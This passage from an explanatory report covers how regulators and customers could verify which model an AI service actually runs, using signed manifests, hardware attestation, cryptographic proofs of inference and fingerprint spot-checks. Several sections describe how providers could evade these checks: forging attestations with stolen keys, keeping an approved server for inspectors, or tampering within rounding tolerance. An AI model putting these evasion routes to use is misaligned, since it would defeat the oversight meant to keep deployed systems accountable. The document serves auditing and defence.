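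Oracle is also less independent than it was under Project Texas, because it now owns part of the business whose code it helps to review. It still has good reason to look for tampering by ByteDance, but less reason to expose something the venture's own managers did.

### Slot machines

Gambling regulators have an easier version of the problem. A manufacturer submits a slot machine's program to the regulator or an approved laboratory, which tests it and records the hash of the approved version. An inspector later opens a machine in a casino, connects a reader to the memory that holds the program (or removes the memory chip), and computes the hash. If it matches the recorded hash, the machine contains the approved program. The inspector can then put a tamper-evident seal on the compartment.

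The inspector has to use a trusted reader, since a rigged machine could simply display the right hash if asked to compute its own.

This works because the inspector can choose any machine without warning and physically hold the part that contains the program. On a traditional machine, that part almost entirely determines the odds, and it may stay the same for years because changes need approval. The inspector doesn't have to check every machine. If a casino had rigged 40 of its 2,000 machines, a random check of 100 would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one.

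Inspectors themselves can undermine the method. In the 1990s Ron Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used his inside knowledge to rig slot machines. The method is also much less effective when a game runs on a remote server. Britain's Gambling Commission therefore requires online casino operators to monitor whether games pay out as designed, in addition to having them tested before release.

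### What changes with an AI service

Hashing the weights is easy. At one gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes, and developers usually split large models into many files that several machines can hash at once. But the servers may load different files from the ones the auditor examined. Engineers often convert weights to another format, lower their precision, or divide them among chips, and each step produces new files with new hashes.

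An inspector can check the conversion like any other build, by running it independently on the audited weights and comparing the result with the files on the server. Unlike training, conversion normally gives the same result every time if the provider fixes the software and settings. This check would expose the pharmacy chain if it had loaded an undeclared low-precision copy after an audit of the full-precision weights.

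The deployed copy is harder to get. British telephone companies ran the equipment that Huawei made, so an inspector could have asked them for the installed program without going through Huawei. The provider of a hosted service controls the servers, decides which of them an inspector sees, and usually controls the software that reads the files. It could keep an approved copy on the disk for inspectors to hash while the server answers from a different one. Only trusted hardware can report what is in the server's memory. Unannounced checks of randomly chosen servers are still worthwhile, because they can catch a server that missed an update and they force a dishonest provider to maintain the deception on every machine.

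AI services also change much faster than telephone equipment. HCSEC aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, while a chatbot's provider may change a prompt or a filter several times in a week. Compiling and hashing each new version can be automated, but people have to judge which changes matter. A regulator could agree on a list of permitted configurations in advance, as *CertClaim* proposes, and require a new audit only when the provider uses a configuration that isn't on the list or replaces the weights.

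Checking that the deployed weights and serving program match the inspected ones also does not cover the prompts and filters, which servers often load separately, sometimes while the program is running.

### What a manifest would have to contain

An inspector therefore needs a manifest, a signed list of the hashes and settings of everything that affects the answers. The manifest for the pharmacy's chatbot would have to include the following.

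| Part | What the provider records | A change that would alter the record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the audited files, the conversion program and the converted files | A low-precision copy |
| Tokenizer and model settings | Hashes of the files that split text into tokens and describe the model's structure | A file left over from an older model |
| Serving program | Hashes of the source, the build tools and the finished program, including its numerical libraries | The patch that stores conversations |
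| System prompt | Hashes of the template and of the code that fills it in | The line favouring the chain's own brand |
| Sampling settings | Every permitted value | A higher temperature |
| Filters | Hashes of their models and rules, with the thresholds | A stricter threshold |
| Router | The full rules, including experiments on a share of users | The cheaper model at night |
| Leaflet store | A hash of each leaflet and one of the complete list | Out-of-date doses |
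| Outside tools | The supplier and version of each | A switch to another search engine |
| Hardware | Chip types, drivers and firmware | A move to chips that round numbers differently |
| Coverage | The servers and dates to which the manifest applies | A group of servers running something else |

A system prompt may contain the date and the customer's name, which makes its final text differ between conversations, so the provider should hash the template and the code that completes it. The provider can't hash a search engine that another company runs, and can only list in the manifest the version that the supplier reports. If the supplier changes the engine without notice, the manifest will be wrong even though the provider was honest.

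A provider could publish most of the manifest without revealing its secrets, since nobody can work backwards from a hash to a long, unpredictable file. Short entries are easier to guess. A temperature between 0 and 2 with two decimal places has only 201 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and giving the random numbers only to the inspector.

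The regulator should receive each manifest when it takes effect, and each one should include the hash of the one before. The provider then can't alter an old manifest after a scandal without causing a hash mismatch. It could still file a false manifest, but it would have signed a dated statement that an investigator might later disprove. For instance, if xAI had been filing manifests when Grok praised Hitler, a regulator could have demanded the instructions that the company later blamed, hashed the files that contained them, and checked whether the manifest in effect on the day of the posts listed those files.

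## Having trusted hardware report what the server runs

A provider that wants to hide a change can sign a false manifest, but some processors can produce their own record. They hash the software they load and sign the hashes with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This is called remote attestation, and it lets someone in another country check which software a server has loaded. Companies have used it for AI services since 2024, mostly to convince customers that nobody is reading their conversations. A regulator could use the same records to check that a server runs the audited version.

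### How the check works

Trusted hardware protects part of a machine's memory, called the enclave, from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and from the owner's engineers. Early enclaves had room only for a small program. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) large enough to hold a language model.

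Suppose the pharmacy chain moves its chatbot into an enclave. A customer's phone could then check it as follows.

1. Before selling the processor, its maker puts a secret signing key inside and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The serving program loads the weights, hashes them and adds the result to the record.
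4. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights and the public encryption key.
6. The phone checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and compares the measurement and the hash with a list of approved versions.
7. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the customer's question with the public key from the report, so only the program in the enclave can read it.

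If the report didn't include the encryption key, the company could pass on a genuine report from a server running the declared program and answer the question on a different server. And if the program doesn't hash the weights, the report identifies the software but not the model.

Many systems build up the measurement one component at a time:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The firmware enters the record first, then the operating system, then the serving program. Each component is recorded before it starts running, so a patched program cannot remove its own hash. But the record describes the software only as it was when it loaded, so the measurement stays the same if an intruder later takes over the approved program through a bug.

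Whether the check catches the pharmacy's private patch depends on who keeps the list of approved versions. If an auditor keeps it and adds only versions it has examined, the patched version fails because it has a different measurement. If the pharmacy keeps the list, it can add the patched version, which will then pass every check.

If only an inspector asks for the reports, the provider can keep one approved server for the inspector and use other servers for everybody else. The check is much stronger when every customer's device requires a report before sending anything. The provider often writes the app that makes this check, so somebody has to examine the app too.

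### Public logs of approved software

A provider that keeps its own list could show different lists to different people. The inspector's list might contain only the clean version, while one customer's phone receives a list that also includes a version that copies conversations.

A public log prevents this by giving everyone the same list of versions. The provider can add to the list but can't remove anything from it unnoticed. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it signs. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a version is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, which a phone can check instantly. If phones accept only versions in the log, a provider can't use a special version on one customer without listing it publicly.

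The operator could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing them to different people. The logs would have different final hashes, so anyone who compared them would notice, but logs offer little protection if nobody checks them.

Web browsers already rely on logs like these to catch fraudulent website certificates. Microsoft offers a similar service for software, and points out that even attackers who steal a signing key can't hide what they sign with it. A log entry that contains only a hash is of little use, because nobody can tell from a hash what the software does. The blogger deeglaze argues in *Transparency has value* that, at a minimum, the program file should be available so that others can compute the measurement themselves and analyse the program.

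### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests, such as summarising an email, that are too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. The servers originally all used Apple's own chips. Their operating system has no remote login and no general-purpose logging.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes measurements of all code on the servers in a public log. It releases the program files for every production version within 90 days, or once relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, phones may be sending data to software that outsiders know only by its hash. Apple also publishes some of the source code that matters most for security, and a research environment that runs a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac.

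Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server has a valid certificate and that its measurement matches a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and the credentials sent with the request are meant not to identify the user. Apple designed this so that an attacker could not steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server. It would also help an inspector, because Apple would find it hard to treat the inspector's requests differently without knowing which ones they were.

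In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They also reported that Apple's builds are not reproducible, so nobody can confirm that a program file came from the published source code. The files lack the labels that would make compiled code easier to follow, and outsiders can't examine the model. Apple offers no public interface for querying the model, so the researchers had to disable security features on a Mac to send it their own questions. They repeated some of these questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and found no sign that the model had changed.

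They also found a mismatch between the source code and the service. Each request includes a token showing that the device may use PCC, and the published code verifies the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still answered, so the check seems to be switched off. In another test, servers accepted credentials from two different Macs in the same request, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have rejected them.

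Neither fault let anyone use PCC without a valid credential, and neither exposed users' messages. They also don't show that the attestation failed, since the servers may well have been running exactly the program files in the log. But an inspector who had read only the source code would have believed the servers were checking those signatures.

### Other AI services

Microsoft's Azure offers a language model in an Intel TDX enclave. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the model comes with a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs the model. Including the system prompt makes the policy unusually useful, because a check of the weights alone would miss changes like the one that made Grok praise Hitler.

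Tinfoil (2025), a small company that sells attested AI services, puts its application code on GitHub. GitHub's machines compile the code and publish the measurement in a log run by Sigstore, a software-signing project. An outsider can trace a running program back to its source, but as of January 2025 had to trust GitHub to compile it honestly. Tinfoil was working on reproducible builds to remove that dependence.

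Google disclosed less when it launched Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on its own chips. It said that an external auditor had validated the design, and left deeper independent verification to a "roadmap". An auditor's approval of a design is weaker evidence than a report that each user's device can check. In November 2026 Google was preparing hardware that could let it disclose more, including its first chip for confidential AI work. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google had paired this chip with AMD processors.

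None of the largest commercial services provides attested answers, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which examined the programming interfaces of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. Google and Amazon rent out trusted hardware but don't make it available through their model interfaces. Anthropic has published a technical design for confidential use of its models, but customers can't use a design to check what is running. The paper argues that these companies could meet a requirement to provide attestation within two or three years, because the hardware already exists and the remaining work is to connect it to their products.

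Attestation is also less informative if outsiders can't work out what a measurement stands for. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, set out to reproduce the measurements of 115 trusted-hardware deployments. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a published measurement to compare with, or both. The researchers attempted the other 27 and matched ten, seven from public documents alone and three with the developers' help. The sample ranges from databases to blockchains and includes 31 academic prototypes, none of which the researchers could match. Leaving those out raises the success rate only from 9% to 12%.

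Many of the obstacles were trivial. One Microsoft program matched only after its developers revealed the name of the folder in which they had built it. Two others created a new security certificate during every build, so no two builds could have the same measurement. Of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed, ten said their projects did not prioritise or even consider reproducibility. Another interviewee described the risk of neglecting it: "if this assumption breaks, then our system breaks". A regulator that accepts attestations would do well to require reproducible builds, or at least the program files, as part of the same order.

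### Binding a test result to the weights

A provider may not want to share its weights with an auditor, and the auditor may not want to share its test questions, since the provider could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in an enclave that neither side can look into. Both sides first check a report showing that the enclave runs software they trust. The provider then sends in its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the test program and questions.

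The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed report tying the result to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. If the provider later attaches a good score to different weights or swaps in easier questions, the hashes won't match.

The researchers tried this with a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's enclaves. These enclaves run on ordinary processors and have limited memory, so they had to reduce the weights to four bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

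| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct exam answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, higher-precision weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that ratio matches the cost of four cores without an enclave ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine.

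Cost is a minor problem for an audit. A test that used a million tokens would cost $58, but it would take more than six days on one such machine, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. The machine would be too slow to run a public chatbot.

### From an audited file to the live service

The signed result describes a set of weights and a test, so the pharmacy chain could publish an excellent score for one set of weights and serve a different set from machines without trusted hardware.

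Schnabl and colleagues describe a separate procedure for making the link. A second enclave, which answers questions from the public, downloads the audit report from a public log, loads the provider's weights, and stops if their hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, it sends a signed report that binds together the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. A patient who was told a wrong dose could keep that report and later prove to a regulator which model had recommended the dose.

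The link exists only if the provider runs its public service this way and customers' devices reject answers without a valid report. Even then, it doesn't cover the system prompt and the filters unless the enclave's software keeps them fixed or includes their hashes in the report.

The design has a weakness when the audited model is a low-precision copy. The provider can prove that the copy came from the full model, audit the copy, and then serve the full model. The proof is sound, but the two models can behave differently. In the experiment, the low-precision version answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly and the higher-precision version 58.9%, although a difference in how much text they could process may have contributed. A regulator should insist on testing the version that people will use.

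### The cost on a GPU

Recent Nvidia GPUs have their own protected mode, which allows attestation with far less overhead than in that experiment. Cai and colleagues measured this overhead in 2025 by running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single H100 GPU with the protected mode on and off.

| Load | Measure | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Tokens per second | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
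| One request | Wait for the first token | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| 64 requests at once | Tokens per second | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |
| 64 requests at once | Wait for the first token | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |

A busy provider cares most about total output under load, which fell by 3%. A person reading a chatbot's answer would not notice an extra 11 milliseconds.

These figures may not apply to the largest models, which need many GPUs working together. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected mode did not support this. In March 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See* still called it impractical to run a large model entirely inside trusted hardware, because of memory limits and lost speed.

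Three months later Apple announced that it was doing something very similar. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running Apple's most demanding models, built with technology from Google's Gemini, on protected Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple didn't say how much overhead the protection adds, so the overhead for a frontier model remains unclear. But the approach is hard to call impractical now that a company plans to use it for a feature on its phones. Methods that prove a computation with mathematics instead of a trusted chip are still much slower.

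### Trusting the chip maker

Anyone who accepts an attestation trusts the company that made the processor. If that company keeps copies of the signing keys, or issues a certificate for a key that isn't in a genuine chip, it can produce a valid attestation for software that no server is running.

In an ordinary cloud service, the chip maker and the AI provider are different companies, but Apple filled both roles in PCC as first built. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys, which limited what the system could guarantee to users. PCC offered good protection against a careless or corrupt Apple engineer but weaker evidence against a decision by Apple itself to deceive users, although Apple said that an outside observer monitored the checks on new servers.

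The version in Google's data centres is better in this respect. It combines chips from Intel, Nvidia and Google, and for any component that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestations that rest on at least two independent makers. A forger would need to get help from both makers or break the security of both. Apple still approves all the software. In June 2026 it said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the early service had fewer than the design describes.

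### The physical attacks of 2025

Researchers can also extract the keys without the maker's help. In 2025, several university teams broke the security of trusted hardware with cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, an attack that used about $50 of parts, defeated Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory. WireTap, which cost under $1,000, recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. TEE.fail, at a similar price, extended this to current memory and to both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. TEE.fail also showed that forged processor reports could make work on an unprotected Nvidia GPU look protected. The attacks exploit the fact that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone who watches the memory traffic for long enough can learn from the repetitions.

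Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD had issued a firmware update for BadRAM, though, an earlier attack that used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size. Reports include the firmware version, so a verifier can reject servers that haven't installed such an update. The newer attacks are harder to fix, because changing how a processor encrypts memory generally requires new hardware and may slow the processor.

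The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly worries about hackers. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because all these attacks require physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and an AI provider with its own data centre has both. The provider could use a stolen key to sign a false report that its servers run the audited version.

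To fake an attestation, a provider would have to open its own servers, fit devices to them and keep its engineers quiet, which is much more incriminating than editing a configuration file. Attestation is therefore a strong check on a provider that cuts corners, but a determined one with a hardware laboratory could defeat it.

Apple's arrangements suggest how to make that harder. Apple photographs the components of its own PCC servers at high resolution during manufacture, then seals each server and activates a tamper switch. For the Google data centres, it keeps a permanent record of every machine in the fleet, so a key stolen from a machine outside the fleet should not be enough. A regulator could ask for the same record and send inspectors to open a random sample of the servers, much as gambling inspectors do with slot machines.

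### Parts outside the enclave

A report covers only what the enclave measured, and an AI service usually depends on more than that. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a design whose reports cover the virtual machine, the program packages inside it, the commands that start them and the storage attached to them. The design still relies on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to keep different users' requests apart.

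The pharmacy chain could put its weights, serving program, prompt template, sampling settings and filter in the enclave. The leaflets change more often, so the program could instead check each one against a signed list. The router is harder to control. If customers' phones encrypt their questions for approved servers only, a router outside the enclave can't send them to an unapproved one. But if the approved list includes both the main model and the cheaper one, the router can still send a third of the night-time questions to the cheaper model, and every report will be genuine. To prevent that, the phone would have to request a specific model and reject reports from servers running any other.

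If the chatbot consults a search engine that another company runs, attestation can show that the chatbot sent the query, but not how the search engine chose its results.

Personal memory creates a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that the service would store information that persists across a user's devices. This information can change the answers a user gets, but no list of approved measurements could include it because it differs for every user and changes all the time.

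Hardware reports would also not reveal some faults, even if every part of the service ran inside the enclave. In 2025, a compiler bug sometimes made Claude drop the most probable next word. The reports would still have been valid, because the servers were running the software Anthropic had approved.

### Approved software can still misbehave

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built two programs to show how little a valid report reveals about what software does. Both receive a photograph, resize it and send it back. One also secretly keeps enough information to reconstruct a small version of the picture.

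The researchers put both programs in a public log and sent each the same 27 photographs. Both programs passed the attestation and log checks and returned bit-for-bit identical pictures. In a separate test with files from 1 to about 94 megabytes, the hidden work took 3 to 57 milliseconds.

The dishonest program didn't store the photograph itself. It stored a gradient, the set of numbers that would tell a neural network how to adjust its weights after seeing the picture. This sounds harmless, but for some networks it amounts to a copy. Suppose that a unit in the network's first layer multiplies the picture's pixel values x by weights w and adds a number b. If δ is the effect of a small change in the unit's total on the network's error, then

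gradient for w = δx, and gradient for b = δ.

Dividing the first by the second gives x, the original pixels. The researchers recovered every 64-by-64-pixel picture almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of stored data.

Husain and Nguyen ran this experiment on their own machines, and they don't claim that Apple does this. They also approved the dishonest program themselves, and the client rejected it once they removed it from the log. PCC has a defence that their test lacked. Apple's servers discard the keys to their storage at every restart, so a hidden copy would also need a way out of the server. The experiment is best read as a warning against approving programs that nobody has examined, because a valid report shows only that the server runs an approved program.

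When the source code is public, people can read it before trusting the measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026), from the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a method for code that a provider wants to keep secret. One enclave compiles the source code and signs a report linking it to the resulting program. A second enclave runs automated checks on the same source code, such as searches for known types of fault, and signs the results. Both reports together prove that the running program came from code that passed the checks, without revealing the code outside the enclaves.

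The pharmacy's customers could then learn that the serving program had passed a check for code that stores conversations, but they would still depend on the quality of that check. An automated tool that looked for saved text might easily miss a saved gradient. Checks on source code also reveal very little about the weights, which could still contain a hidden preference for the chain's own brand.

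## Checking the computation itself by proof or by repetition

Attestation requires trust in the chip's maker and doesn't show that the software calculated a particular answer correctly. An inspector can avoid both problems by checking the answer itself. Either the provider proves mathematically that the answer came from a particular set of weights, or somebody repeats the calculation and compares the results. Proof is much stronger evidence, but it takes tens of times as much computing as producing the answer. Repetition takes far less computing than proof, but whoever does it needs the weights.

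### How a provider proves an answer

1. Commitment. Before it serves anyone, the provider computes a short value from the weights, much like a hash, and publishes it. It cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones.
2. Answer. The user sends a question, along with a random number that fixes the service's sampling. The provider then can't try several random seeds and keep the answer it prefers.
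3. Proof. The provider writes the whole calculation as a huge set of equations. It then produces a proof that the committed weights, the question and the answer satisfy all of them.
4. Verification. An inspector's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, without seeing the weights.

Checking can be much quicker than calculating. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that table A times table B gives table C, and each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the work in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. The inspector can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

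A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 75 million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the provider didn't know r when it produced C.

An inspector without the weights can't do this directly because A is secret. Modern systems use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a whole table to a claim about a single value at a random point. The provider then proves that this value is consistent with its commitment. To avoid exchanging messages with the inspector, the provider derives the random choices by hashing everything it has already written, so it can't pick ones that suit a false answer. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing else about the weights.

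A provider can't feasibly produce a valid proof for an answer that the committed model would not have given. A proof would therefore expose faults that hardware reports miss, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025.

### From 15 million weights to 400 billion

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkCNN, one of the first practical systems, took 88.3 seconds to prove the output of an image classifier with 15 million weights. In 2024 zkLLM became the first to handle a language model with 13 billion weights. Its developers reported a proving time of 803 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed the public release on a different version of the graphics card, and the results implied a proving time of about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers.

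Critics of these proofs have sometimes overstated how slow they were. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, calculated that zkLLM would need 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token reply and 18 more to check it. To get 23 days, they counted the 986 seconds zkLLM takes to commit to the weights for every token, although a provider needs to commit only once. To get 18 days, they treated proving time as checking time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and measured a checking time of 2.36 seconds.

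Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Sable comes from the company MoonMath.ai, and FlashProve comes from Anthropic and several universities.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | VGG-16, 15 million weights | 88.3 s for one image | 341 KB | – |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388.3 s | 183 KB | 2.36 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | 19 s |
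| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 220 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB per request | – |

The systems ran on different chips, so their times are only roughly comparable. Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, so the step from Sable to FlashProve is smaller than it appears from the total number of weights.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The overhead for FlashProve is 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Earlier systems had overheads of about ten to a thousand times.

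The two systems prove different things. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random sampling and the point where the reply stops. According to Solberg, a competitor, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the single most likely next token after a stretch of text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but a reply that the provider had cut short would still pass.

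Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, which makes it more relevant to closed models. Its developers proved the protocol secure in the proof-checking language Lean, but they only tested the program that implements it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and could help verify agreements about the pace of AI development. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that predates these two systems, called proofs of this kind early-stage infrastructure and not yet a replacement for ordinary serving. That still seems right if a provider had to prove every answer. But Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, and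 an inspector doesn't need a proof of every answer. If a provider had to prove one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after it had replied, the overheads above would add roughly 4% to 10% to its computing.

Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network, with the weights that connect them. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker because a change elsewhere in the network may go unnoticed. Each check also reveals some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves a sample of the layers, for models of up to 70 billion weights.

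### Converting the model to whole numbers

The equations in a proof use whole numbers, but AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. To prove its computation, the provider therefore has to convert the model to a whole-number version and serve that version to the public.

Solberg's converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on exam questions and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems. Other measures changed more. The converted Qwen2.5 model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. One of the converted Qwen3 models began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers with step-by-step working, compared with 92 for the original. An auditor who examined only the original would study a model that behaves noticeably differently from the one the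 provider can prove it is running.

### Why the same question gets different answers

An honest service may give a different answer when it repeats a calculation, even with sampling switched off so that it always picks the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers sent one prompt to the same Qwen3 model 1,000 times under this setting and got 80 different outputs.

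Repeating a computation can give a different result, mainly because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and it does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but do billions of these sums, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how the work is divided among chips.

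The order of the sums also depends on other customers' requests. A server processes many requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the software groups the sums. In models like Maverick, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other people's requests can also affect which parts are free. These effects usually don't matter, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ too.

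Providers can remove most of this variation with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines, an AI company, has reported a performance loss of about 5%, and DeepSeek has called its own loss minimal, but both were describing training runs, and a busy public service might lose more. The method works only while the chips and software stay the same. Whole-number arithmetic gives identical results in any order, but it can be slower. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's version generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version and took 2.7 times as long to begin.

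### Fingerprints of the calculation

Without such software, an inspector has to compare intermediate values and allow for some rounding. The inspector gives the model the question together with the provider's finished reply, and the model processes all the tokens at once, which is several times faster than generating the reply again one token at a time.

TOPLOC, the method from Ong and colleagues, uses the values in the model's last layer. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The inspector recomputes the values and counts how many differ in size by a factor of about two. The provider fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 differ this much, and further limits apply to smaller differences.

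In the tests, honest runs on different chips and software never had more than 28 mismatches, while a different model had at least 125. Ong and colleagues also added hidden system prompts, including one that told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, and these caused at least 67 mismatches. The method made no errors in these tests, and it would probably detect the change if the pharmacy chain secretly added a line favouring its own brand. But the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small, and Ong and colleagues expect minor changes to a prompt or slight retraining to be much harder to detect.

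The developers of the model INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC because they relied on strangers' computers to generate text during training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes checks that ran up to 100 times faster than generating the text, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. The strangers did not know which batches the developers would check.

### AFTUNE's spot checks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system meant for closed models, whose weights aren't available to customers.

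1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. It divides the model's layers into blocks of, say, four. While answering, it saves the values that pass from each block to the next and sends the customer their hashes.
3. After receiving the hashes, the customer picks a block at random.
4. An enclave on the provider's premises loads that block's weights and saved input, and checks both against the hashes.
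5. The enclave recomputes the block's output and compares it with the saved output, allowing for rounding.

Each block's output is the next block's input, and the customer knows the original question, so the provider can't invent a convenient starting point. If the provider changes the result anywhere, at least one block won't match.

On two language models, recording made answers take 4% to 15% longer, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. AFTUNE still depends on trusted hardware, and a provider that could forge attestations could defeat it. Its advantage is that the enclave needs to hold only one block, so a large model can run on ordinary chips.

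A provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money will probably produce wrong values in every block, because producing the correct ones would require running the expensive model anyway. A provider that wants to change the answer can tamper with just one block. If a model has 32 layers divided into blocks of four, checking one block at random would have a one in eight chance of detecting the tampering.

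### Checking the words themselves

Karvonen and colleagues point out a gap in TOPLOC's fingerprints. A provider could write a reply with a cheap model, by hand or by any other means, and then run the correct model over the finished text to get genuine fingerprints. The fingerprints would show that the correct model had processed the reply, but not that it had generated it. This trick saves less money than it seems to, because the provider still has to run the expensive model, but it would suit a provider that wanted to put particular words in an answer.

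Their main method, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprints. Many services pick each token by calculating

score = ℓ + T × g

for every candidate and taking the highest. Here ℓ is the model's own rating of the token, T is the temperature, and g is a random number that the software generates from a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can calculate the same scores and see how far the provider's token falls below the top one. If the inspector's best candidate for a dose is "200" with 12.31 and the provider returned "250", which scores 12.30, rounding could explain the difference. If "250" scores 9, it could not.

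On honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds to wrongly flag 1% of honest batches of tokens. At that rate, Token-DiFR detected a model with its weights reduced to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing some intermediate values at 8 bits. A second version, which compares compressed internal values as TOPLOC does, needed as few as two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

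Providers don't normally disclose their seeds. An inspector can avoid needing the seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling, but a dishonest provider could then use the right model only for requests at zero temperature.

### What a provider can hide within the tolerance

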